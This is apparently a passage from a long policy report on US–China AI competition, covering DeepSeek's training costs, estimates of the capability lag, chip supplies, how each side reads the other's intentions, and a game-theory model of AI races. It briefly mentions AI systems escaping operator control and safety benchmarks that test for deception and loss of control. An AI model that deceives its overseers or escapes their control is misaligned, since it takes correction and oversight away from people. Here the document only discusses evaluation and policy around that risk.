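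DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and trial experiments. Like any rental figure for a single run, it also leaves out salaries, data and the purchase of chips. During the final tuning, DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to V3 from a model in its R1 series, and the 5,000 hours do not appear to include the work of making that model.

Two checks suggest that the GPU hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are plausible. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token. For V3 that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Spread over the main run, this is about 340 trillion per second for each chip, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision. A result above the rated speed would have shown that the claim was impossible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a more detailed formula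 and predicted about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate was lower, at 2.9 million dollars, because it assumed cheaper computing. Both checks rely on DeepSeek's own figures for the size of the model and the number of tokens, so neither could detect a false token count.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compared DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better but took 30.84 million GPU hours, eleven times as many as V3. The Llama model also uses eleven times as many parameters for each token, all 405 billion of them, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. Most of V3's saving in GPU hours therefore came from a design that DeepSeek described publicly.

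Outside estimates of DeepSeek's total hardware are much larger. At the end of January 2025 the consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation and had spent about 1.6 billion dollars on servers. DeepSeek has not published a total. The estimate is consistent with the V3 report, since a company with 50,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them. Running 50,000 chips for a year would provide 438 million GPU hours, of which V3's reported training would use about 0.6 per cent. The published cost could therefore leave out a large amount of research.

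In September 2025 DeepSeek's researchers reported in *Nature* that the training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000 on 512 H800s. Including V3, the final training of both models cost about $5.9 million, but some headlines gave $294,000 as the cost of building R1.

Markets reacted only after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent and the company lost almost 600 billion dollars in value, then a record single-day loss. Investors reasoned that if a leading model cost 6 million dollars, AI companies would need far fewer chips. President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. Howard Lutnick said at his confirmation hearing for Commerce Secretary that DeepSeek had got around export controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older and that its cost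 fitted the existing downward trend. Amodei had a commercial interest in playing down a competitor and was also arguing for stricter export controls.

The investors were wrong about demand. Companies used cheaper training to build more and larger models, and by July 2025 Nvidia had become the first company worth $4 trillion. The belief that Chinese companies could come close to the frontier despite the controls has held up. Cai Cuihong, a Fudan University scholar of American policy, made that point about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026).

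A stronger conclusion, that the controls made no difference, had less support from the start. American companies could lawfully sell H800s to China until October 2023, so V3 was a poor test of the stricter rules that followed. DeepSeek's chief executive had said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been an obstacle. Lutnick's accusation has not been publicly proven. In June 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of banned H100s, while Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

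Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people in Washington are still living in the "DeepSeek shock". Chinese models have consistently ranked behind American ones in evaluations over the past year, but commentators still describe China as catching up or winning. Qian thinks they often mistake resources for useful capabilities.

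### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually express the gap as a lag in months, counted from the date the leading side first reached the follower's current level to the date of the follower's release. A lag is easier to interpret than a difference in scores. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record, but a small percentage may only mean that the test is too easy. On MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, V3 had already scored 88.5 per cent in 2024, so later models had little room to pull ahead.

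Epoch AI, a research institute that collects statistics on AI, combines many benchmarks into one index. Using this index, it has estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on average. In January 2026 it used the same index to estimate that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The two results differ partly because some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are American.

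The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compares models only on cyber skills, including attacks on simulated networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute said its setup probably understated the open models' abilities slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

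A 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a range of three to twelve months. 虎嗅网 carried the report in Chinese translation, with an editor's warning to read it critically.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's results, as CAISI read them | V4 Pro and American models, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | About 4 months |
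| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro and public American models, nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| CNAS | Chinese and American systems generally | 3 to 12 months |

Statistical error explains little of this spread. CAISI's margin on V4's score is plus or minus 28 points. The American frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month, so the margin equals about half a month of progress. The choice of tests and of models to compare matters much more.

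Estimates of the gap also depend on their date, because a new Chinese release narrows the gap at once and it then widens until the next one. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, though the model had not become any worse. By November the leading Chinese model on that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that the index had also changed its method in the meantime, which disadvantaged Chinese models. The same article cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and it suggests that the lag could reach nine months as access to chips tightens.

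A model can score far below the leaders yet be only a short time behind them if the leaders are improving quickly. In July UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* nevertheless found the result consistent with UK AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag.

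The ranking can reverse when different models are compared. In November the Israeli company A Security planted flaws in newly built web applications and had each model look for them as part of the company's attack system. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws and GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent, matching or beating five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The company did not test any Anthropic models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* cautions that the result does not mean Chinese models are better at such work in general.

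A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that the best publicly released Chinese models are four to nine months behind the best publicly released American ones. This estimate does not cover models that companies keep in-house or offer only to selected partners, and no outsider has measured those models in both countries.

Government evaluations need some extra caution. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models and to assess "adversary AI systems", so the agency is judging the products of its own government's rival. Its findings have been consistent. In November 2025 CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, but still behind the leading American models. Anyone can repeat much of the work because the models' weights are public. But DeepSeek, for good reason, has no access to the private tests that did most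 to separate V4 from its rivals, so Chinese readers have to take those results on trust.

The agency has changed more than its findings have. In a letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House's China committee, complained that one director had lasted four days and another three months, and asked why the agency had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). The agency has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of the work described here appeared under the old name.

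### How Chinese evaluators judge American models

Chinese evaluators cannot download Claude or GPT, so they must start with what the companies publish. The main source is the system card, a document released with a new model that describes its tests, results and safeguards. Companies can be frank about dangers in these cards, which can be long, but they choose the tests themselves. DeepSeek's figures for V4 made the model look about six months more advanced than CAISI's did, so an American company's figures may also flatter its model.

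Third-party results help to correct for this. Public rankings cover both American and Chinese models, and Chinese groups run their own, including OpenCompass at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In late 2025 Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, launched a platform that compares the risks of leading models from several countries. Western government tests also help Chinese readers, though sometimes less than they could. The coverage of UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave K3's score beside an average for unnamed American models, so Moonshot's engineers could see how far behind they were but not which models K3 was being compared with.

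Chinese evaluators can test American models directly only through resellers or colleagues abroad, and a reseller may substitute a cheaper model. To check for this, they can do what CAISI did with V4 and run a public test to see whether the result matches the official score. A match makes substitution less likely, but the filters around the model remain. If Claude refuses to write an attack, the evaluators cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or a safeguard stopped it. British and American government testers can sometimes examine versions without those filters. Chinese evaluators therefore depend heavily on the American side's own statements about the most dangerous capabilities.

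Those statements conflict. According to Gardels in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, White House adviser David Sacks said in mid-2026 that GLM-5.2 was as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic. UK AISI's cyber tests put the same model months behind. Sacks's comparison was also limited to available models, and the June export order had taken Anthropic's strongest models off the market for more than two weeks.

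Some Chinese assessments are more modest than Sacks's. Cai notes that Moonshot admits in its technical report on K3 that the model trails the strongest closed American systems. An admission against a company's interest deserves more weight than a boast. Other Chinese assessments rely on weak measures. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025), by two researchers in Beijing, infers rapid convergence from MMLU scores, on which the gap between the two countries' best models fell from 17.5 points to 0.3, but strong models have little room left to differ on that exam.

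### How many chips China has

Chinese companies get compute from chips bought before US export controls or under licence, smuggled chips, domestic chips and capacity rented abroad. Estimates of each vary widely, and people often compare totals that include different things.

| Question | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips made in 2025 | 200,000 at most (US Commerce Department) | About 800,000 (SemiAnalysis) |
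| Chips smuggled into China in 2024 | 10,000 (CNAS) | Several hundred thousand (CNAS) |
| China's share of the world's AI compute | About 15% (Epoch AI) | About 39% (a Chinese government institute) |

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's head of export controls, gave Congress the department's figure for Huawei in June 2025. He had a reason to choose a low number, since it suggested that the controls were working. SemiAnalysis, a consultancy, published its much higher estimate that September. It counted a large stock of processors that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made before the supply stopped and that Huawei could still assemble into finished chips. Reports can also differ by a factor of two because Huawei's 910C chip contains two processors, and some writers count processors while others count chips.

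CNAS's range for the number of smuggled chips is wide because smugglers do not report their shipments. Its best single estimate was 140,000, but quoting only that number would leave out most of the uncertainty CNAS described.

Estimates of each country's share of world compute disagree even about which country is ahead. Qian and Liu cite a white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology that gives China 39 per cent of "intelligent computing" capacity and the United States 31 per cent. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large computing clusters gave the United States about 75 per cent and China 15, but covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. The white paper's figure for China probably includes many slower chips that no company would use to train a frontier model. Qian and Liu also count 5,381 data centres in the United States and 449 in China, but these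 counts don't measure the number or type of chips inside.

Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the current American position on 20 November 2026. He said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips that China can buy under licence, while they tried to build a domestic supply. The Straits Times quoted him as saying that they were "probably many years behind". The small number of orders is weak evidence for that, because Beijing has pressed companies to buy Chinese chips whether or not those are as good. Chinese companies could also be years behind in making chips but only months behind in models, as long as they can still get or rent enough foreign chips.

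Recent events offer a partial check on the estimates of rented capacity. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, had postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. Data centres elsewhere in Asia meanwhile have spare capacity. If rented chips supply about a quarter of China's AI compute, as the Institute for Progress estimated, more Chinese developers should report delays after February 2027, when existing overseas contracts above the threshold will need a licence. If few do, either the estimate was too high or companies have found other chips.

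## Reading the other side's intentions

An analyst can download a Chinese model and test how well it writes code, but she can't learn from those tests what the Chinese government wants to use it for. Intentions can change after a single meeting, whereas a data centre takes years to build. People in the same government may want different things, and what they want may depend on what the other country does next. Sometimes nobody has made a decision, so even a well-placed spy could report only that officials are still debating. Officials also have reasons to mislead, for example by sounding relaxed when they plan to race or determined when they feel weak.

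### What counts as evidence

A fact is evidence of an intention only if it is more likely under that intention than under another. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing is sprinting towards superhuman AI. A Chinese leader's speech in favour of safety should hardly change her estimate, because a leader would give it either way. Beijing's pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips, when Washington was willing to license better ones from Nvidia, is more informative. If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a sprinting government would do this and a 50 per cent chance that a more patient one would, her estimate should fall to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29 per cent. These probabilities are guesses, but stating them lets her colleagues see which ones they dispute.

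Chinese officials learn from government plans what their superiors will reward, and foreigners often misread these plans. China's national AI plan of July 2017 made the technology a strategic priority. As Ding recalls, many Western observers mistook this ambition for proof that China already led the field, and called the plan a Sputnik moment. Budgets are better evidence of intentions, since money spent on one thing cannot be spent on another, but the published figures are incomplete.

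The meaning of a speech depends partly on its intended audience. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick answered domestic critics of the sale of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by telling an American television audience that the chip was not even the company's third-best product, and that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported the next month that senior Chinese officials had found the remarks insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

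What companies build is harder to fake. At the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Sixth Tone found many Chinese companies more concerned with making AI cheaper to run than with building the most powerful models. Actions that require a sacrifice are even stronger evidence. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk that hackers would use it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A company that depends on open releases loses users when it delays them. But the delay may have harmed Z.ai little, since Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes the company using the same launch to promote the model to defenders.

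### The dispute over a Chinese race to superhuman AI

Hardly anyone denies that China and the United States compete in AI, but people disagree about whether China is trying to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. Many American officials talk as if it is. In a clip played on a Brookings podcast, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that "the U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

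The best evidence for a sprint toward AGI comes from the companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has described AGI as the company's goal since 2023. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was now a certainty and only a starting point, and that the final goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself and surpass humans across the board. The government has also invested in DeepSeek. The company raised 50 billion yuan in 2026, of which 30 billion came from large institutional investors including the government, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to take seriously the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI.

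Contrary to the usual American criticism of race talk, Edelman, who handled technology policy in the Obama White House, told Brookings that American officials largely use the race to justify policies after the fact, while in China it is "more baked into the dynamic". People who suspect a sprint can also argue that a government with a secret programme would still publish plans about factories and hospitals.

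The opposing case starts with those plans. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the AI Plus policy, which aims for 70 per cent use of AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare and government, and it sets no date for AGI. In July 2026 President Xi named AI Plus among China's recent achievements and linked it to the new five-year plan, which began that year. Local officials have their own reasons to follow the policy, since a mayor gets more credit for a robot factory than for a distant chance of superintelligence. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin says superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability.

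Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, reports that an AI expert from a leading Chinese university described the priorities in similar terms. The expert said there was some interest in AGI, but that it drove neither Party policy nor most investment. Kulacki does not name the expert, who was speaking to a meeting of scientists and campaigners who favour cooperation.

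| Evidence | Reading it supports | Why it does not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders name AGI or superintelligence as their goal | Sprint | Such goals attract staff and investors, and Wu was also selling cloud services |
| The state invests in DeepSeek | Sprint | Liang kept full voting control, and the state invests in many ordinary businesses |
| The Politburo mentions *tongyong rengong zhineng* | Sprint | The phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot |
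| AI Plus sets targets for use | Use across the economy | A public plan would not mention a secret programme |
| Beijing steers companies away from American chips | Use across the economy | It may want to race later, with chips that Washington cannot cut off |

The word AGI causes some of the misunderstanding. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories use it for a system "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. An American who hears a Chinese founder promise AGI may picture a machine that decides the balance of power.

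China's preferences are also hard to separate from what its resources allow. Cai Cuihong, a Fudan scholar of American policy, cites Stanford figures showing that private AI investment in the United States in 2025 was about 23 times China's, although the figures leave out Chinese government funds. A company short of money and chips will work on cheap, useful products whatever its founder's ambitions. Cai rejects the idea that the United States works on frontier AI while China works on applications. She told Guancha.cn that "valuing application does not mean abandoning frontier innovation", and she thinks the two countries' approaches are converging.

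The public evidence in late 2026 is consistent with a Chinese government that gives priority to using AI across the economy and wants its companies to stay close to the frontier. Some founders hope for much more, but the evidence does not show a state-led sprint to superintelligence. Analysts should reconsider this view if Beijing pools the country's scarce advanced chips in one laboratory, lets companies buy every American chip they can, or stops them from publishing their best models. Reports in July said officials were considering limits on access to the strongest models. New export controls followed, and an October briefing in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* concluded that they did not mean the end of open-weight releases.

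### Chinese readings of American aims

Containment, a policy of holding China back, is the explanation closest to Xi's own language. In *Full text*, the official English version of his speech at the Shanghai conference, Xi (2026) asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". He did not name the United States, but Cai does, and she gives a history of its restrictions. In her account, the first Trump administration restricted particular companies, such as Huawei. The Biden administration then targeted everything that limits Chinese models, including chip design, manufacturing equipment, software tools and high-speed memory. Its officials promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, but Cai observes that the range of controlled technologies kept growing.

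Chinese analysts have plenty of supporting material. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan, where Cai is deputy director, recorded American moves around the May 2026 summit. It noted that a House committee advanced a bill to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment, and that Anthropic argued in a report published on the day of the presidents' meeting that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes to cut the American lead to a few months. But the center also recorded Secretary of State Marco Rubio's acknowledgement that Trump had agreed to the sale of certain chips to China, which a strict policy of containment would have ruled out. In August, Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make other countries choose between the American and Chinese camps.

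Those plans fit a drive for dominance at least as well as they fit containment. Cai thinks American policy changed in Trump's second term from keeping technology away from China to "contesting dominance over the global AI ecosystem". She points to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which proposes exporting a complete set of American chips, models, software and standards to allies. The plan's title begins with "Winning the Race". American officials rarely deny wanting to lead, and Bessent has said that the government wants to keep its lead over China, so a Chinese reader can reasonably conclude that Washington wants to stay ahead. It is harder to tell what Washington would do with the advantage, and officials who agree on keeping the lead may disagree about that. Cai warns against sorting American departments into hawks and doves. In her view, the Treasury worries about financial side effects,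 Commerce about lost markets, and the Defense Department about unlikely but disastrous outcomes.

Many people in China doubt that American concern about AI safety is sincere. Developers told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese companies have more compute, because labs short of compute are more likely to cut corners. Anthropic gave doubters another reason in July 2026, when it acknowledged putting tracking code into its programming tool Claude Code to catch distillation. A Chinese government database then warned users of a "backdoor". Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI* quoted an unnamed security expert calling the episode a "blatant targeting of China". Because the remark was anonymous and appeared in a state newspaper, it is better evidence of what Beijing is willing to print than of what Chinese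 engineers believe.

Some Chinese experts do take the concern seriously. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) described the mood after the May summit. In August, Cai proposed that the two countries look for common ways to test models for malicious code, help with biological weapons and behavior that departs from human goals. She probably would not have proposed this if she thought American worries were insincere.

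American policy can have all these motives at once. Export controls cost Nvidia sales, which suggests that the officials behind them are serious, but a Chinese reader cannot tell from this whether those officials fear a Chinese weapon, a Chinese competitor or a badly tested model. Bessent added to the confusion in May by saying that the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead", as ORF Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture* reports. He may have been reassuring Americans that talks were not a concession, but in Beijing his words suggest that the United States could lose interest in safety if it lost its lead.

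### How each side talks about loss of control

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference for the first time in July 2026, calling for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", a line quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, and its memo collects encouraging statements and omits discouraging ones.

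Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls this Xi's first known reference to loss of control (*shikong*) in AI specifically. He had applied the idea to future technologies in general in January. She is cautious about what he meant, because Chinese officials who call AI "controllable" may be thinking of political control, cybersecurity or reliance on domestic suppliers. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, described human control broadly, as preserving human judgement and power. Western researchers usually use "loss of control" to mean that a system escapes its operators. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests that another reason for the change is that Beijing could treat such dangers as remote while Chinese models lagged, but wants to look like a responsible leader now that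 they are near the frontier.

Visitors to the same conference came away with different impressions. Graylin reported that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities and that regulators still understood safety mainly as control of information. He expects talks framed around loss of control to fail, and thinks the two sides could more easily discuss criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. His co-author Paul Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and saw a maturing network of institutes behind them. Both can be right, because Graylin was describing companies and regulators, and Triolo mostly research bodies.

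The research bodies had been moving this way for some time. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that summer of losing control over AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a think tank under the industry ministry added tests for deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026. A Concordia AI briefing in September noted that China's AI regulator had also raised the danger. Practice has been slower to change. Concordia AI's tests in early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while those against loss of control stagnated. In 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul had fulfilled them, and that companies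 from other countries also had a patchy record.

In the United States the companies have been more outspoken than the government. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several Chinese scientists signed it too. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. But these companies continue to build the systems they warn about, and a Chinese reader may give that more weight than the warnings.

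Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Washington's tone has since softened. The June 2026 executive order focuses on cyber capabilities, and Trump has spoken of guardrails without saying what they should prevent. Outside government, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes an American team presenting a method for spotting early signs of loss of control at forums in Shanghai and Beijing.

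In China, the president and state institutes have said more about loss of control over AI than companies have, while in the United States, companies have said more than the government. An American researcher who talks only to Chinese companies may therefore conclude that China does not care about the risk, and a Chinese diplomat who reads only White House statements may conclude the same about the United States.

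### What military documents can show

Outsiders learn about the People's Liberation Army's interest in AI largely from tenders, the notices in which its units invite suppliers to bid. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used them for *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), identifying 343 contracts for AI equipment among more than 66,000 purchasing records published in 2020, or about one in two hundred. Many of the contracts were for analysing intelligence, predicting equipment failures or guiding unmanned vehicles. The researchers estimated that the army spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

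That work is careful, but the records it relies on have limits. Units don't publish their most secret purchases, so the records probably overstate the share of routine equipment. Suppliers and officers also know that "intelligent" is a fashionable word, and they may apply it to an ordinary camera system. A tender shows what somebody wanted to buy, but the product may never arrive or may not work.

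In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen Chinese army tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek. The tenders show that some units wanted to try a capable model that anyone can download for free. An unnamed American official had accused the company of willingly supporting the army, but the tenders do not show that it helped.

Chinese analysts of the American military have more documents to work with, but those documents are partly advertising. A Pentagon directive updated in January 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Readers can take this as a restraint or as permission, since the directive does not ban autonomous weapons and lets the appropriate level vary with circumstances. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years to offset China's advantage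 in numbers, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy stating that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. He was trying to speed up a slow bureaucracy, but a planner in Beijing can't safely assume this was his purpose.

Cai says the Pentagon reads such documents for the worst case, and military staffs in Beijing have the same reason to do so. A tender for target-recognition software or a memo praising speed could come from a reckless programme or a cautious one. Cai therefore puts preventing military miscalculation first among possible areas of cooperation. The two presidents' pledge on human control of nuclear decisions is useful, but tenders and policy papers cannot show whether either side is keeping it.

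### How a wrong belief can come true

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers because it had broken the terms of a sanctions settlement, and ZTE soon had to stop its main operations. Within weeks, according to Kristy Loke, another of Graylin's co-authors, Xi warned the country's top scientists that China could neither buy nor beg for essential technologies such as chips. Trump lifted the ban in July. The ban was a response to one company's misconduct, but Chinese leaders prepared for a threat to their whole industry and pushed harder to replace American technology.

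Officials in Washington saw that push as a bid for dominance. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies, including advanced chips. The next month the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to all of China. Chinese leaders had feared this threat in 2018, with limited grounds, and now it was real. Each government could cite the other's actions as proof that it had been right from the start.

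The ZTE ban was only one cause of this. China had already set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and American officials had separate worries about the Chinese army's use of advanced chips. But the ban gave supporters of self-reliance their best argument. Kulacki notes that some analysts think American restrictions have sped up Chinese progress, though he accepts that nobody can know how the industry would have developed without them.

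The same thing could happen with safety. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, so Washington should keep the talks narrow and apply maximum pressure through export controls. Chinese developers told Graylin that less compute means less safety testing. If they are right, poorly tested Chinese models would then seem to confirm that China never cared about safety. But the developers have an obvious interest in making this claim, and Graylin gives no figures for tests that companies have dropped. Companies in China have also recently signed commitments and not kept them, which supports McGuire's argument.

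An analyst can guard against this mistake by checking what her own government did in the months before the behaviour she is trying to explain. For example, if Chinese companies stop discussing their overseas data centres in 2027, she might suspect a secret training programme, but the American rule of November 2026 would also give companies with nothing to hide a reason to keep quiet.

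## Deciding which gaps to close

A government that corrects a rival's false belief can sometimes prevent a needless race. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But accurate information can also start a race. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, American officials learned that they had underestimated the Soviet programme. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority, but he then pushed the delayed American project, and the United States had a satellite in orbit within four months. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) discusses both cases. Before sharing a fact or asking for one, an official has to predict how each side will respond to it, and game theory offers some help.

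### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a contest to build the first very powerful AI. Many later models of AI races build on it.

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is how fast it could build the AI if it ignored safety. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely.
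2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s.
3. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI.
4. The AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level. With probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that harms every team equally.
5. The winner receives 1 if the AI works, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If a rival's AI works, a losing team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that at e = 0.4 a team considers a rival's victory 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. At e = 1 it considers them equally bad.

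Each team then settles on the safety level that is best for it given the other teams' choices, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The level depends on what the teams know.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

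If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams choose more safety because they expect to win without cutting corners.

If every team knows everything, the gap Δ between the top two determines the outcome. The second team can overtake a leader with safety level s by dropping its own level to just below s − Δ. It would then receive about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s for losing, so it has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore sets s at Δ/e.

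| What each team knows | Winner's safety (never above 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
| Its own capability | c/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Every capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ < e; otherwise add (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] to that |

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 2, and team A has a capability of 1.5 while team B has 1.4. When each knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety level of 0.75 and B chooses 0.7. A wins, and the probability of disaster is 25 per cent. If they then learn each other's capability, they see that the gap is only 0.1. A cuts its safety level to 0.1, B drops all precautions, and the probability of disaster rises to 90 per cent. If B's capability had been 0.4 instead, the gap would have been 1.1. A could then have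 chosen complete safety and still won, so the same disclosure would have removed the 25 per cent risk.

The formulas give the average over all the capabilities that two teams might have.

| Two teams | Know nothing | Know their own | Know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning harm caused by true information. In the last row, though, teams that know both teams' capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own, because with less enmity the second team has less reason to take a desperate risk.

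In the model, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', but governments cannot choose that condition. The researchers argued in 2013 that AI teams effectively did not know their own capability, because nobody knew how hard it was to build AI. Companies in both countries now sell working models and can measure them. A government in 2026 can therefore choose only how much its rival learns, and the model does not settle in general how much is safest.

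### When revealing strength makes a race safer

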